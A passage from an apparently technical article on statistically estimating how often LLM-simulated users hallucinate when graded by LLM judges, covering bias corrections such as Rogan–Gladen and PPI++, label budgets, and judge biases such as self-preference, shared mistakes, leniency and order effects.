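| Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 98.0% | 0% |
| 98.5% | 0.9% |
| 99.0% | 1.7% |
| 99.5% | 2.5% |

If the judge's sensitivity is 60%, raising its assumed specificity from 98% to 99.5% raises the simulator's corrected hallucination rate from 0 to 2.5%. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 99.5%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% lowers the corrected rate from 2.5% to 1.9%.

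Nearly all the replies are correct, so even a small share of false alarms among them can outnumber the real errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are false. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still catches enough violations.

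As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the running example, it is six tenths of the flagged rate. Under this rule, a judge that flags 2% of replies would need a specificity above 99.8% for developers to skip the correction. The 1.33% rate of tool hallucinations in PayPal's test is even more sensitive to false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flagged one clean conversation in 75 would report that rate even if the tools never hallucinated.

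Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labels. To estimate a specificity of 98.8% to within half a point, with 95% confidence, people have to label about 1,800 correct replies:

1.96² × 0.988 × 0.012 / 0.005² ≈ 1,800

The correction then divides that half point by 0.388, so the uncertainty in the true error rate is about 1.3 points. Estimating the true rate to within half a point would take about 12,000 correct replies. Few developers will pay people to read that many, but a program can label them cheaply when the simulated tool also exists as real code.

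### What the labels can support

Suppose people have labelled the 1,000 turns in the running example, and the judge then reads 100,000 new turns from the same simulator and flags 2% of them. The corrected rate is again 2%, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are only estimates:

- Sensitivity, based on 20 errors, has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61%. Across that range, the corrected rate goes from 3.8% down to 1.3%.
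- Specificity, based on 980 correct turns, has an interval of 97.9% to 99.3%. Across that range, the corrected rate goes from 0% to 3.3%.

Lee and colleagues provide a formula that combines these uncertainties with the uncertainty in the flagged rate. It gives an interval from 0% to 3.8%. The 20 errors that people found in their 1,000 turns give a narrower interval on their own, from 1.3% to 3.1%, so the developers would have a more precise estimate if they ignored the judge's results on the other 100,000 turns.

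This isn't unusual. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge is better than using them to estimate the error rate directly, assuming the judge can read an unlimited number of replies. The judge has to be quite accurate, and it helps most when about half the replies are wrong. By their formula, the running example would need almost six times as many labels with the judge as without it. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

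Developers who use the correction can choose which labels to collect. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect replies, estimating how often the judge errs on each kind, and using those estimates to divide the remaining labels. When errors are rare, most labels should go to correct replies, since specificity contributes most of the uncertainty. The best split in the running example is about eleven correct replies for each error. Ten correct replies are too few for a pilot here, though, because a judge with a specificity of 98.8% would pass all ten 88% of the time.

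### Few errors, or none

If reviewers read n replies and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 100 replies therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is probably below 1%, reviewers would have to find no errors in 300 replies.

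*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful reviews of a simulated user. The benchmark tests whether agents can complete tasks across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In some tasks, the agent needs a detail that only the user knows, such as the new time for a family dinner. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the user and is given a goal and a short list of hidden facts. It uses the list to answer direct questions and declines to answer anything else.

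Human reviewers read 100 conversations, each from a different task, covering ten agent models and five of the software frameworks that agents run in. With access to the simulator's prompt and hidden facts, they checked whether its replies were grounded in those facts, disclosed what the agent asked for, and stayed in role. They found no problem in 97 conversations. The 95% interval for that share is 91.5% to 99.0%, so between 1% and 8.5% of conversations may contain an error.

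In one of the three failures, the simulated user corrected a detail after the agent had already sent the message. In another, it left out a requirement about how to communicate. In the third, it approved a second message although its goal allowed only one. Only the third might count as a hallucination under the narrow definition, so the hallucination rate in this sample would be 1% or less, with an upper limit of about 5%.

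This estimate needs no correction for a judge's mistakes, but it depends on the reviewers noticing every error. The second reviewer of each conversation could see the first reviewer's assessment, so their assessments were not independent.

In the same benchmark, a judge model decides whether agents followed their instructions. People who checked 100 of its verdicts found no mistakes. Yang and colleagues then examined 180 of its decisions about individual requirements, half passes and half failures, and found 11 errors. The second sample overrepresents unusual cases, so 11 in 180 is not the judge's overall error rate, but the errors show that a judge can make mistakes even when a check of 100 verdicts finds none.

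### Running the same script many times

The rule of three and the usual intervals assume independent conversations. Yang and colleagues came close to independence by choosing 100 different tasks. PayPal's team instead ran 51 scripts ten times each, and a confusing script that causes a simulator error in one run will probably cause errors in others.

The formula for correlated judges works here too. If the correlation between runs of the same script is 0.5, PayPal's 510 conversations provide about as much information as 93 independent ones:

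510 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 93

Nobody has published this correlation for PayPal's simulator, but the agents' results in *MultiVerse* suggest that it can be high. When Yang and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task twice, one run succeeded and the other failed in only 21.7% of pairs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about half of the pairs, given the average success rate of 49%.

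To allow for this, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to calculate intervals for the agents' scores. They draw tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all the runs of each task they draw, and recalculate the score. They do this 10,000 times to see how much the score varies. Developers can do the same with a simulator's error rate by drawing scripts instead of individual conversations.

The bootstrap doesn't work if reviewers found no errors, since every new sample will also contain none. In that case, applying the rule of three to the number of scripts, not the number of runs, gives a cautious upper limit. For 51 scripts with ten runs each, the limit is 0.6% if all the runs are independent, but 5.9% if the runs of a script always succeed or fail together.

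### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction can give impossible answers. If the judge in the running example flagged none of 1,000 new turns, the corrected error rate would be −3.2%. Software usually replaces a negative rate with zero, which hides a change in the judge's specificity. A judge that wrongly flags 1.2% of correct turns would almost never flag none in 1,000, so its specificity must have been higher on these turns than on the calibration set.

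Developers can still get an upper limit if they trust the judge's sensitivity. Using a judge that catches 40% of errors on the 1,000 turns is roughly equivalent to using one that catches every error on 400 turns, so the rule of three gives a limit of 3/400, or about 0.75%. With only 50 turns, the limit would be 15%.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge can barely tell errors from correct replies. Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge separates them. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags errors and correct replies equally often. The correction divides by J, so when J is close to zero, small mistakes in the inputs cause large mistakes in the corrected rate. At a J of 0.1, a mistake of half a percentage point in specificity moves the corrected rate by about five points.

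A less obvious danger is calibrating a judge on one simulator and using it to grade another. Suppose two simulators both make errors in 2% of turns, but the second uses vaguer language, such as "about three weeks back". The judge wrongly flags 1.2% of the first simulator's correct turns and 3% of the second's, so it reports error rates of 2.0% and 3.7%. If the developers correct both rates using the first simulator's false-positive rate, the second simulator's error rate appears to be 6.5%. The correction increases the false difference between the simulators from 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

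Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two judges graded answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
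|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate calibration set for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate calibration set for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction produced a falsely precise estimate that was further from the truth than the raw scores. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so a calibration that worked for one model did not work for the other. Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the false precision, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The fourth method identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

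Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before comparing them. If the values clearly differ, developers shouldn't use the same calibration set for the models. Similar values are reassuring but don't prove that sharing a set is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead.

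### Prediction-powered inference

The fourth method in that comparison is a version of prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It starts with a random sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled, and uses the sample to measure how far the judge's overall rate is off:

true rate ≈ people's rate in the sample + (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

PPI doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but a poor judge can still make the result less precise than using people's labels alone. PPI++ prevents this by multiplying the part in brackets by a weight, which is lower when the judge's verdicts correlate less with people's labels. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only people's labels, so it remains stable when the judge is nearly uninformative.

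Suppose people found errors in 2% of the 1,000 labelled turns and the judge also flagged 2% of them, but the judge then flags 2.6% of the 100,000 new turns. The best weight for this judge is about 0.39, so the methods give three different answers:

- PPI: 2% + (2.6% − 2%) = 2.6%
- PPI++: 2% + 0.39 × (2.6% − 2%) ≈ 2.2%
- Rogan–Gladen: (0.026 + 0.988 − 1) / 0.388 ≈ 3.5%

The right choice depends on why the judge flagged more. If the same simulator wrote all the turns, the labelled sample may have contained slightly fewer flagged turns by chance, and the small adjustment PPI++ makes is appropriate. If the new turns come from a worse simulator and the judge is as accurate as before, the true rate is about 3.5%, and both versions of PPI are too low.

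Researchers recommend different methods partly because they have different situations in mind. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the error rate differs between the calibration set and the new data. It can therefore use planted errors for calibration, provided that the judge catches natural errors as often as planted ones. PPI needs a random sample of the simulator's own replies.

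Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assume that such a random sample is available, and prove that PPI is then more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The running example shows how large the difference can be. With 1,000 labelled turns and 100,000 judged ones, the standard errors (the typical size of the random error in each estimate) are:

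| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.1 |
| PPI | 0.49 |
| People's labels alone | 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.41 |

PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a single simulator with a fresh random sample of labels, though it barely improves on using the labels alone. Fiedler also found it the most reliable method for comparing models, as long as each model has its own labels.

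*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another method, which builds the judge's two error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. One version lets those rates vary by kind of output, which could help if a judge is good at spotting wrong order numbers but often misses invented symptoms.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against ever running statistical tests directly on a judge's raw scores, however well the judge agrees with people. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial agreement" would have led researchers to publish a false finding. Arawjo's software applies PPI automatically and requires at least 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors, since 15 random replies from a simulator with a 2% error rate have a 74% chance of containing no errors.

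### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. They considered yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of human labels, and any method of combining them that is unbiased, meaning right on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, then even an unlimited number of verdicts can make each human label worth at most this many:

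1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, ρ is 0.39 and ρ² is 0.15, so the limit is 1.18. With the judge's help, 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,180 without it. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. This judge falls below the lower threshold even though it agrees with people 97.6% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and a judge therefore can't do better than halve the number of labels, under this condition:

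50% ≤ judge's agreement with the true labels ≤ share of the evaluated model's outputs that are correct

They present this limit as a problem for testing new models that may be better than the judge. It can also apply to developers who audit a small simulator with a much stronger judge, though they might assume it doesn't. The condition compares how often the judge grades correctly with how often the simulator replies correctly, so a more accurate simulator requires a more accurate judge to escape the limit. Replying in character as Dana is easy, and the simulator in the running example gets 98.0% of turns right. The judge gets 97.6% of its verdicts right, so the condition holds however capable the judge is in general.

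If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the simulator, where ε is less than 1, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. Suppose a judge caught 17 of the simulator's 20 errors and wrongly flagged 2 correct turns. It would make 5 mistakes, a quarter as many as the simulator, so the limit would be 8. Given its actual correlation, each label would be worth about 4.1 labels without the judge.

In Dorner and colleagues' own tests, the savings were usually smaller than the limit of 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only the best judges available at the time exceeded that limit, and only when grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a yes or no, increased the savings somewhat. The tested models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

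High agreement also doesn't ensure that a judge ranks simulators correctly. As Dorner and colleagues show, a judge that agrees with the true labels 97.6% of the time can misestimate a simulator's error rate by up to 2.4 points in either direction, and the direction can differ between simulators. Without more information about the judge's mistakes, developers can't be sure of ranking two simulators correctly unless their true error rates differ by more than 4.8 points.

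The limit on savings assumes that people label a random sample. Developers can do better by having people label a larger share of flagged turns than of passed ones and adjusting for it, much as Dobi and colleagues do with posts that a separate model scores as risky. In the running example, the best split of 1,000 labels would be about 83 flagged turns and 917 passed ones from the larger set. This would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,420 random labels, compared with 1,180 under PPI++.

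## Biases of model graders

A judge is biased if its mistakes tend in one direction or depend on something irrelevant, such as which model wrote the text. Developers can measure a consistent bias on labelled replies and correct for it. A bias that differs between simulators is more harmful, because it can make one simulator look more accurate than an equally accurate one.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own output more favorably than equally good output from other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models that could identify their own text tended to prefer it.

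Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for it in yes-or-no checks. They chose criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For the criteria that an output really failed, they calculated how often the judge passed it anyway. This is the judge's miss rate, or 1 minus its sensitivity. They then compared two miss rates:

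ratio = miss rate on the judge's own outputs / average miss rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and the difference was statistically significant for only two judges. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall.

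A miss-rate ratio of 1.5 would hardly matter in most audits. Suppose two simulators each make errors in 4% of replies, and the judge misses 10% of the errors by an unrelated simulator but 15% of those by its own model. Ignoring false alarms, the measured error rates would be 3.6% and 3.4%. With a ratio of 6, the judge would miss 60% of its own model's errors, and the measured rates would be 3.6% and 1.6%.

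Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to stop a judge model from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this self-preference by about 8%. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken it.

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two outputs than when they answered yes-or-no questions. To compare two simulators, developers should therefore have the judge check each one separately against its script. A majority vote of judges from five model families also reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

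### Separating preference from quality

A judge may also favor models from its own family, meaning related models from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because, when the family is strong, its models' answers may actually be better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers by models from those families. No judge graded its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points and other families' answers an average of 46%, so it looked strongly biased. The Yi judge gave about 50% to both Yi's answers and the others', so it looked fair.

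But the other judges also liked Qwen's answers, giving them 54% and Yi's only 42%. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family about 7.6 points more than these outside judges did. The difference in answer quality had made the Qwen judge look more biased than it was and had hidden the Yi judge's bias. Across the four families, the excess ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it remained when the researchers accounted for which answers people preferred.

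Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, such text was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as other text. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The tested models also date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different now.

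Developers can use the same design with two judges and two simulators. If one judge reports fewer errors for both simulators, it is probably more lenient. If each judge reports relatively few errors for the simulator from its own family, the judges are probably biased toward their own families. People still have to label some of the disputed replies to find out which judge is more accurate.

### Three verdicts on one simulated patient

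Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMedBench*, tested AI doctors in online consultations with a simulated patient, played by Gemini-3.8-Flash. Three judges then checked the patient's replies against the medical record:

| Judge | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 97.89% | 2.11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.93% | 1.07% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 99.54% | 0.46% |

The highest error rate is more than four times the lowest, even though the accuracies are almost the same. If errors were independent, a consultation with ten factual replies would have a 19% chance of containing at least one error based on GPT-6.1-Sol's grades, and a 4.5% chance based on Gemini's.

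The most lenient judge, Gemini-3.8-Flash, also played the patient. Self-preference or shared mistakes could explain its leniency, but it may also miss errors by any simulator, or GPT-6.1-Sol may raise false alarms. Gemini did not flag at least 78% of the replies that GPT-6.1-Sol flagged, and each of these is either an error Gemini missed or a false alarm by GPT-6.1-Sol.

Zhu and colleagues report no human labels for these replies, so we cannot tell which judge is right. Having the same judges grade a patient played by a GPT model would show whether Gemini is lenient in general. If each judge also selected which replies to count, their rates may have different denominators.

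All three figures leave out a common kind of error, invented details that the record doesn't mention. A reply counts only if the judge can compare something in it with the record, and it fails only if it contradicts the record. Accuracy doesn't fall when a patient invents a headache, so it isn't a full measure of hallucination.

For one part of the doctors' grades, Zhu and colleagues count an apparent contradiction or fabrication only if a model from a second family confirms it. Requiring two flags reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If each model independently caught 80% of errors, both would flag only 64% of them.

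### Shared mistakes

Suppose Dana's script says that she doesn't want a refund unless the shop can't exchange the kettle. A simulator that misreads the negatives might have her ask for a refund straight away. A judge that misreads the sentence in the same way will pass the reply and may even quote the script as evidence.

When a judge checks a simulator's output against a script, mistakes that both models make are more dangerous than favoritism. The judge has little room for favoritism when the script plainly gives a different order number. But it can't flag an error that it makes itself, and a second judge that makes the same mistake will seem to confirm the verdict.

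Planted errors may not reveal that a judge misreads the same lines as the simulator. Suppose a judge misreads 5% of script lines. It will miss about 5% of the simulator's errors if its misreadings are independent of the simulator's, but half of them if it misreads half of the lines that the simulator misreads. Its sensitivity measured on randomly planted errors would still be about 95%, because most of those errors would involve lines that the judge reads correctly.

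Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

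Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after controlling for company and size, so a strong judge may share a strong simulator's mistakes even if it comes from another company.

Kim and colleagues then graded the models using one model's answers as the answer key. Each model that served as the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it shared them. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own company. Simulators are usually weaker than their judges, so shared mistakes will tend to make the simulators' error rates look too low.

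*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when judge models marked written answers right or wrong. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

To test whether similarity explained such results, Goel and colleagues used a measure built like Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% by chance. If they agree on 87%, their similarity is about 0.3. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

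The judges in both studies had no independent answer key. A simulator's judge has the script, so the effect should be smaller for plain facts such as order numbers. It could be larger where the script needs interpretation.

Shared mistakes may also explain GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code. If GPT-5 could tell why its program would fail, it would probably have written a better one, so its own failures are the ones it is least able to detect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which counts self-preference only when a judge prefers its own bad answers more often than equally bad answers by another model of similar ability. In a simulator audit, the errors go uncounted whether the cause is self-preference or shared mistakes, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

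Adding judges helps only a little, since the ten judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues also report that changing the prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, but independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. About half of these shared errors came from seeing contradictions too readily, so shared errors can also make a simulator look worse than it is.

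People or running code can provide an independent check. Developers should have people read some of the replies that every judge passed, especially those that depend on complicated lines in the script. Developers can also simplify those lines in the judge's copy. For example, the wording "She wants an exchange and will accept a refund only if that is impossible" gives a judge fewer chances to repeat the simulator's misreading.

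### Small simulators trained on the judge's output

A small simulator is cheap to run, and developers can train one on conversations written by a large model. If they also use the large model as the judge, it will be grading a model trained on its own output.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this arrangement with general chatbots. They trained copies of the same small model on answers by different teachers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the teachers and Mistral-7B as the student, each teacher gave its own student a win rate about 24% higher than the average of the win rates the two teachers gave it. If that average was 50%, a student would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

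The bias almost disappeared when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where it occurred, it was strongest for the smallest students, which had one to three billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that these models mostly learn superficial features, such as the teacher's format.

The training method made a large difference:

| How the student used the teacher's output | Average bias |
|---|---|
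| Training on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Training on the teacher's preferences between answers | 5.2% |
| Seeing a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

A simulator with only a few judge-written examples in its prompt is therefore much less of a concern than one trained on thousands of them.

A small simulator trained on the judge's output is the hardest case because it makes more errors than a large model would, in a style the judge tends to rate highly. It may also have learned the judge's own mistakes. If the customers in the training conversations often agreed to a wrong order number, the simulator may do the same, and the judge may again miss the error.

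Asking the judge whether it recognizes the student's text won't solve this. In Li and colleagues' tests, judges did no better than guessing, although a small classifier was right 82% of the time about which of three teachers had trained a student. Rewriting the text is also unreliable. A neutral style cut the bias from 17.5% to 9.0% for one pair of teachers, but paraphrasing slightly increased it in a separate test with human labels. For a simulator, rewriting could also add or remove the errors that the judge is supposed to find.

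Using a judge less closely related to the teacher works better. The bias fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the teachers but not identical, and to 2.8% with older, less similar models from the same families. If no unrelated judge is available, developers can calibrate the judge on labelled examples. In the test with human labels, calibration cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

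These experiments measured which of two answers a judge preferred. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so it may have little effect on a simple check of an order number. Developers should still measure the judge's sensitivity on the student's own errors, because figures from another simulator could overstate it.

### What changed when PayPal changed the judge

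Chuang and colleagues also tested how much PayPal's results depended on the choice of judge. By default, one model played the customer and the tools, tracked the state of the database and judged the results. The paper is inconsistent about the model's name, but it was apparently GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort. If so, the middle column below shows the effect of changing only the judge:

| Agent | Default model in every role | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge only | Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role |
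|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks that an agent completed, according to the judge. With Gemini as the judge, the percentages fell by 5.5 to 11.9 points, but the agents stayed in the same order.

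The scores show little sign of favoritism. When Gemini replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the Gemini agent lost 10.3 points, about as much as most of the other agents. The trained Qwen agent lost the least, whereas preference leakage would have made it lose the most, because it had learned from GPT-5's conversations.

The size of the differences was less stable than the order. Training appeared to improve Qwen3-30B by 11.7 points under the default judge and by 18.1 under Gemini. With Gemini as the judge, using it to simulate the customer and tools as well raised every agent's score by 5 to 11 points. A completion rate therefore depends on the simulator and judge as well as the agent.

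Chuang and colleagues report only completion rates for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much PayPal's hallucination rates depend on the judge.

### Habits that affect every simulator

Judges also have habits that don't depend on who wrote the text. Some matter much less when the judge answers yes-or-no questions about a script than when it gives scores or compares two replies:

| Habit | Effect on yes-or-no checks | Effect on scores and comparisons |
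|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Real errors pass | Scores are too high |
| Preference for confident wording | Confident errors may pass, and hesitant correct replies may fail | Confident replies score higher |
| Preference for longer text | Usually small | Long replies gain an advantage |
| Preference for the first or second reply | None if the judge sees one reply at a time | Can decide which reply wins |
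| Scores bunched at the top | None | Differences disappear |
| Unstable verdicts | Mostly extra false alarms when errors are rare | Scores and winners vary |

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) supports this general pattern. Various biases affected judges less on factual questions than on questions about which answer people would prefer, where the answers were often closer in quality.

### Leniency

A lenient judge passes too many errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which models checked AI-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with the same rates in a simulator audit would detect errors with a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25%.

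Like the judge in the running example, such a judge would understate the error rates of bad simulators but not those of good ones. With a specificity of exactly 96% and a sensitivity of 25%, it would report an error rate of 10.3% when the true rate is 30%, and 4.4% when the true rate is 2%.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) models leniency with two numbers. With probability c, the judge applies the criteria correctly. Otherwise it guesses, and passes the reply with probability p. This gives:

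specificity = c + (1 − c) × p

sensitivity = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

If p is above 0.5, the judge is lenient. Adding the two equations and subtracting 1 shows that c equals Youden's J. For the judge that catches 40% of errors and passes 98.8% of correct turns, c is 0.39 and p is 0.98. Its verdicts look as if it checks the script for 39% of turns and passes 98% of the rest without checking. Real judges may not work this way, but c measures a judge's ability separately from p, its tendency to pass replies when in doubt.

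An early example of leniency comes from *SIMULBENCH* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which asked language models to act as a Linux terminal, a chess game or a password generator, and had GPT-4 score their responses from 1 to 10. One person reviewed 100 of GPT-4's grades and explanations and found 83 reasonable. Most of the other 17 scores were too high. Seeing GPT-4's explanations may have made its grades seem more reasonable to the reviewer than they would have in a blind comparison.

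Planted errors directly test for leniency if they resemble the simulator's natural errors. If several judges are available, developers can also count a reply as wrong even if only a minority of them flag it. In *Beyond Consensus*, this worked better than a majority vote, but it was still limited because each judge rarely recognized invalid output. A correction based on a small set of human labels worked better still, with a maximum error of 1.2% in the estimated share of valid feedback.

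### Order, length and confident wording

Order bias, also called position bias, means that the verdict depends on which of two answers comes first. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would do so in only half of cases. The judges chose the first answer in 78% of comparisons.

Stronger judges are less affected by the order in which they see the responses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts by the small Qwen3-1.7B and between 12% and 15% of those by several MiniMax models. Even the lower rates are enough to change the result when two simulators are close.

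The usual remedy for order bias is to show each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties. This removes the advantage of position, but if the verdicts conflict for half the pairs, developers learn almost nothing from that half. Order bias could affect the results in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, where a judge chose the more faithful of two simulated users, but it can't affect a judge that checks Dana's replies one at a time.

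The same study tested for length bias by adding harmless padding to answers. The bias score was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In a simulator audit, length bias would favor talkative customers when the judge scores naturalness or overall quality. Longer messages also tend to contain more real errors, because they make more claims that could be wrong. Developers can separate this effect from the judge's bias by adding the same small talk to correct and incorrect replies and checking whether the verdicts change.

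*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests LLM judges for 12 biases, including preferences for assertive wording and appeals to authority. Most were severely affected by many of them, and even a strong 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was highly susceptible to several.

Confident wording is a particular concern with simulated users, because developers often tell them to sound unsure. Four replies from Dana can test for it:

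| | Correct number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | "It's order 4471" | "It's order 4417" |
| Hesitant | "4471, I think?" | "4417, I think?" |

The judge should pass both replies in the first column and flag both in the second. If it passes the confident wrong number more often than the hesitant one, Dana's tone is affecting its grades. A simulator that sounds sure of everything would then appear more accurate than one that hedges. Developers need many of these sets, since one set shows little about how a judge grades in general.

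### Scores bunched at the top

When a judge gives nearly everything a high score, small differences in the average are hard to interpret. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent against simulated customers. GPT-4.1 scored the simulator and human experts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as keeping to the customer's profile and responding in a suitable tone. The simulator averaged 4.897 and the humans 4.885.

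The simulator and the experts both averaged between 4.75 and 4.98 on all seven criteria. The simulator scored higher on four criteria and the experts on three. The researchers describe the simulator as slightly better, but the overall difference of 0.012 is too small to be useful without a measure of its uncertainty. The scores could be close because the two groups were equally good or because GPT-4.1 rarely gave less than 5.

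The average also doesn't distinguish a simulator with only minor flaws from one that sometimes fails completely. A score of 4.897 could mean that about 10% of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 5, or that 2.6% were 1, the lowest possible score, and the rest were 5.

Developers should publish the number of replies with each score and include deliberately bad replies to see whether the judge uses the lower end of the scale. They should also include harder cases, since every model scored above 8 out of 10 on the easier conversations in *SIMULBENCH*, while the harder ones separated the models much more clearly. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of judges rarely giving low scores, because a contradicted fact counts as an error however good the rest of the reply is.

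### Verdicts that change between runs

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. When the simulator makes few errors, this randomness tends to make it look worse than it is. Suppose a judge is accurate except that it randomly reverses 1% of its verdicts. If the simulator makes 20 errors in 1,000 turns, the judge would on average wrongly flag about 10 correct turns and miss 0.2 errors, so the flagged rate would rise from 2% to about 3%.

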